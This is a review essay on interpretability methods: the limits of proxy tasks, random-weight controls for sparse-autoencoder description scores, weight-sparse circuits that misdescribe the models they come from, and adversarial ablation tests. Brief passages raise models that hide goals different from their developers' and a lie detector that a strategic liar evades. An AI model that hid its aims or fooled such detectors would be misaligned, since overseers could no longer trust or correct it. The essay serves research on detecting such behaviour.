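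Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data and failed when the data changed. Google DeepMind concedes much the same point with a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would pass a test full of such admissions but miss a more strategic liar.

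The two sides therefore agree that a proxy can mislead. The pragmatic remedy is to keep testing on different data and look for cases where the proxy and the goal diverge. This works best when engineers can observe and correct failures. It is less suitable for arguing that a model will behave safely in a situation nobody has been able to test.

Saphra's demand for evidence from training addresses a different gap. She also supports practical standards. She co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* with Orgad, Barez and colleagues, which proposes judging interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible. Barez and colleagues, who also include Saphra, list forecasting a model's behaviour and intervening on its training among the safety uses of studying how models learn. Those uses require evidence from training. Such evidence is much less important for explaining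 one output of a finished model, because training history alone can't show which heads the model used for it.

### The case for continuing to look for circuits

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) gives two main reasons for trying to understand networks fully. First, some hypotheses are hard to distinguish without looking inside the model, such as whether it behaves well because it shares its developers' aims or because it is hiding different ones. Second, researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Gao compares this approach to finding a software fault with a debugger instead of changing settings until the program runs.

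Gao writes that every current technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, and he takes this as a reason to develop techniques that do better on progressively stricter tests. In a reply to the essay, one critic argues that self-repair and attention heads that reduce the probability of the right answer make even approximate guarantees difficult in practice. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, also says he sees no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

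This is a strong objection to using circuits as guarantees, but a circuit can be useful without providing one. Li and Subramani's results cast doubt on precise editing, yet they think circuit discovery "can still be useful" if researchers are more careful about what they claim. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. Designers can use the idea of an induction head in a new model even if ordinary transformers could have learned to copy in some other way.

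However, a partial account is useful only if it is accurate about the part it describes. Recent work on two other methods shows that an inaccurate interpretation can easily pass a common test.

### Scores that random networks can match

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature and then test the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether good scores on such tests depend on the model being studied having learned anything.

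The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it. The language model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained models on inputs that replaced every token with fresh random noise.

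In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were close to chance. The gap in scores between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may still be correct. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, so one of its features might respond reliably to "garden", and a description that says so would score well. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while those in the random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned to compute.

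*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control for interpretability in general. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The equivalent control for a circuit would be to run the same search on a randomised network and see how good the best result looks.

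Induction heads easily pass a simple version of this control. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, high prefix-matching scores appeared only with training. This shows that training produced the structure, but a by-product of training would pass too. Comparing a model with random networks can therefore expose a false discovery, but it can't show that the model uses the structure.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

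The other warning is about circuits themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the parts it needed for one narrow task. In his essay, Gao says that these circuits can explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with roughly half a dozen neurons and attention channels. By comparison, each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has 64 such channels.

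They tested each circuit by replacing all activations outside it with their averages over the whole training text (mean ablation). This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues', which used averages from similar sentences.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the work with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. He reports that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and that these circuits looked interpretable. He then tested whether the circuits described what the intact models did, and found four problems.

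He first pruned a model for a nonsensical task, continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and "when rita went to the woods," with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes (individual neurons or channels) did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes, but pruning for the nonsensical task had still produced behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

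The other problems appeared on sensible tasks. In one intact model, a head attended from the last token to the name, as expected. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels carried almost nothing except names. Some nodes also changed roles. For example, one responded to male names in the intact model and to female names after pruning.

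The last problem is that a circuit may not predict how the intact model behaves on new inputs. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The two people always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer, either matching the first person's gender or choosing the opposite of the second person's. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, the intact model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs did well enough on the original task to count. Many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun on the new sentences.

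The intact model may use the nodes in Drori's circuits, but the circuits fail as explanations because they carry out a different procedure from the model's. As Drori says, his results do not show that training sparse models is a mistake. He used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. He suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

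The IOI circuit is less prone to this problem because Wang and colleagues traced its heads through the intact model instead of searching for the small set that scored best. The problem can still arise, since the isolated circuit's success on sentences that repeat both names was misleading.

Some automated tools may have a built-in tendency to misdescribe models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a tool that replaces a model's MLPs with simpler features whose connections researchers can trace. In a toy model with a known algorithm, the tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, which matched the model's behaviour but misrepresented how it worked.

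### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

Drori's post drew a reply from a researcher who had seen similar failures in other work. If a search can remove any nodes it likes from a large network, it can choose ones whose effects cancel out and so arrive at almost any answer with very few nodes. The proposed remedy is an adversarial ablation test:

1. The researcher chooses the nodes to keep.
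2. An optimisation procedure, the adversary, chooses which of the other nodes to ablate, looking for the combination that raises the loss most.
3. The circuit passes if the loss stays low even then.

For example, suppose A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. The total is 4. Ablating B and C together leaves it at 4, so A alone looks like a complete circuit. The adversary would ablate B but not C, and the score would fall to 1.

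The adversary can also break a good circuit by exploiting random noise in particular prompts. The reply therefore suggests making the adversary choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts.

Some ambiguity remains even with that restriction. B might be left over from early in training, and C might be a later component that cancels it, the kind of entanglement Saphra describes. A would then correctly explain the answer, but the circuit would still fail the test. So passing is strong evidence that everything outside the circuit can be ignored, but failing doesn't show that the circuit is a by-product or that its description is wrong.

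Goodfire, an interpretability company, has built the same idea into a method for splitting a model's weights into small pieces. Its *Interpreting LM Parameters* describes training the pieces so that a few of them can account for each output, even when an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate. The full paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), applies the method to a language model with 67 million weights and reports that the method is not yet as robust as its developers would like, because ablating certain sets of supposedly unimportant pieces still changes the output drastically.

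The paper argues that such cases are extremely rare because they require ablating very particular pieces on very particular inputs, and that a short description of the model can therefore still be "*mostly* mechanistically faithful". This is a reasonable defence of partial accounts that aim to explain ordinary outputs. It is a weaker defence of safety arguments, which must cover rare failures that could do serious harm.
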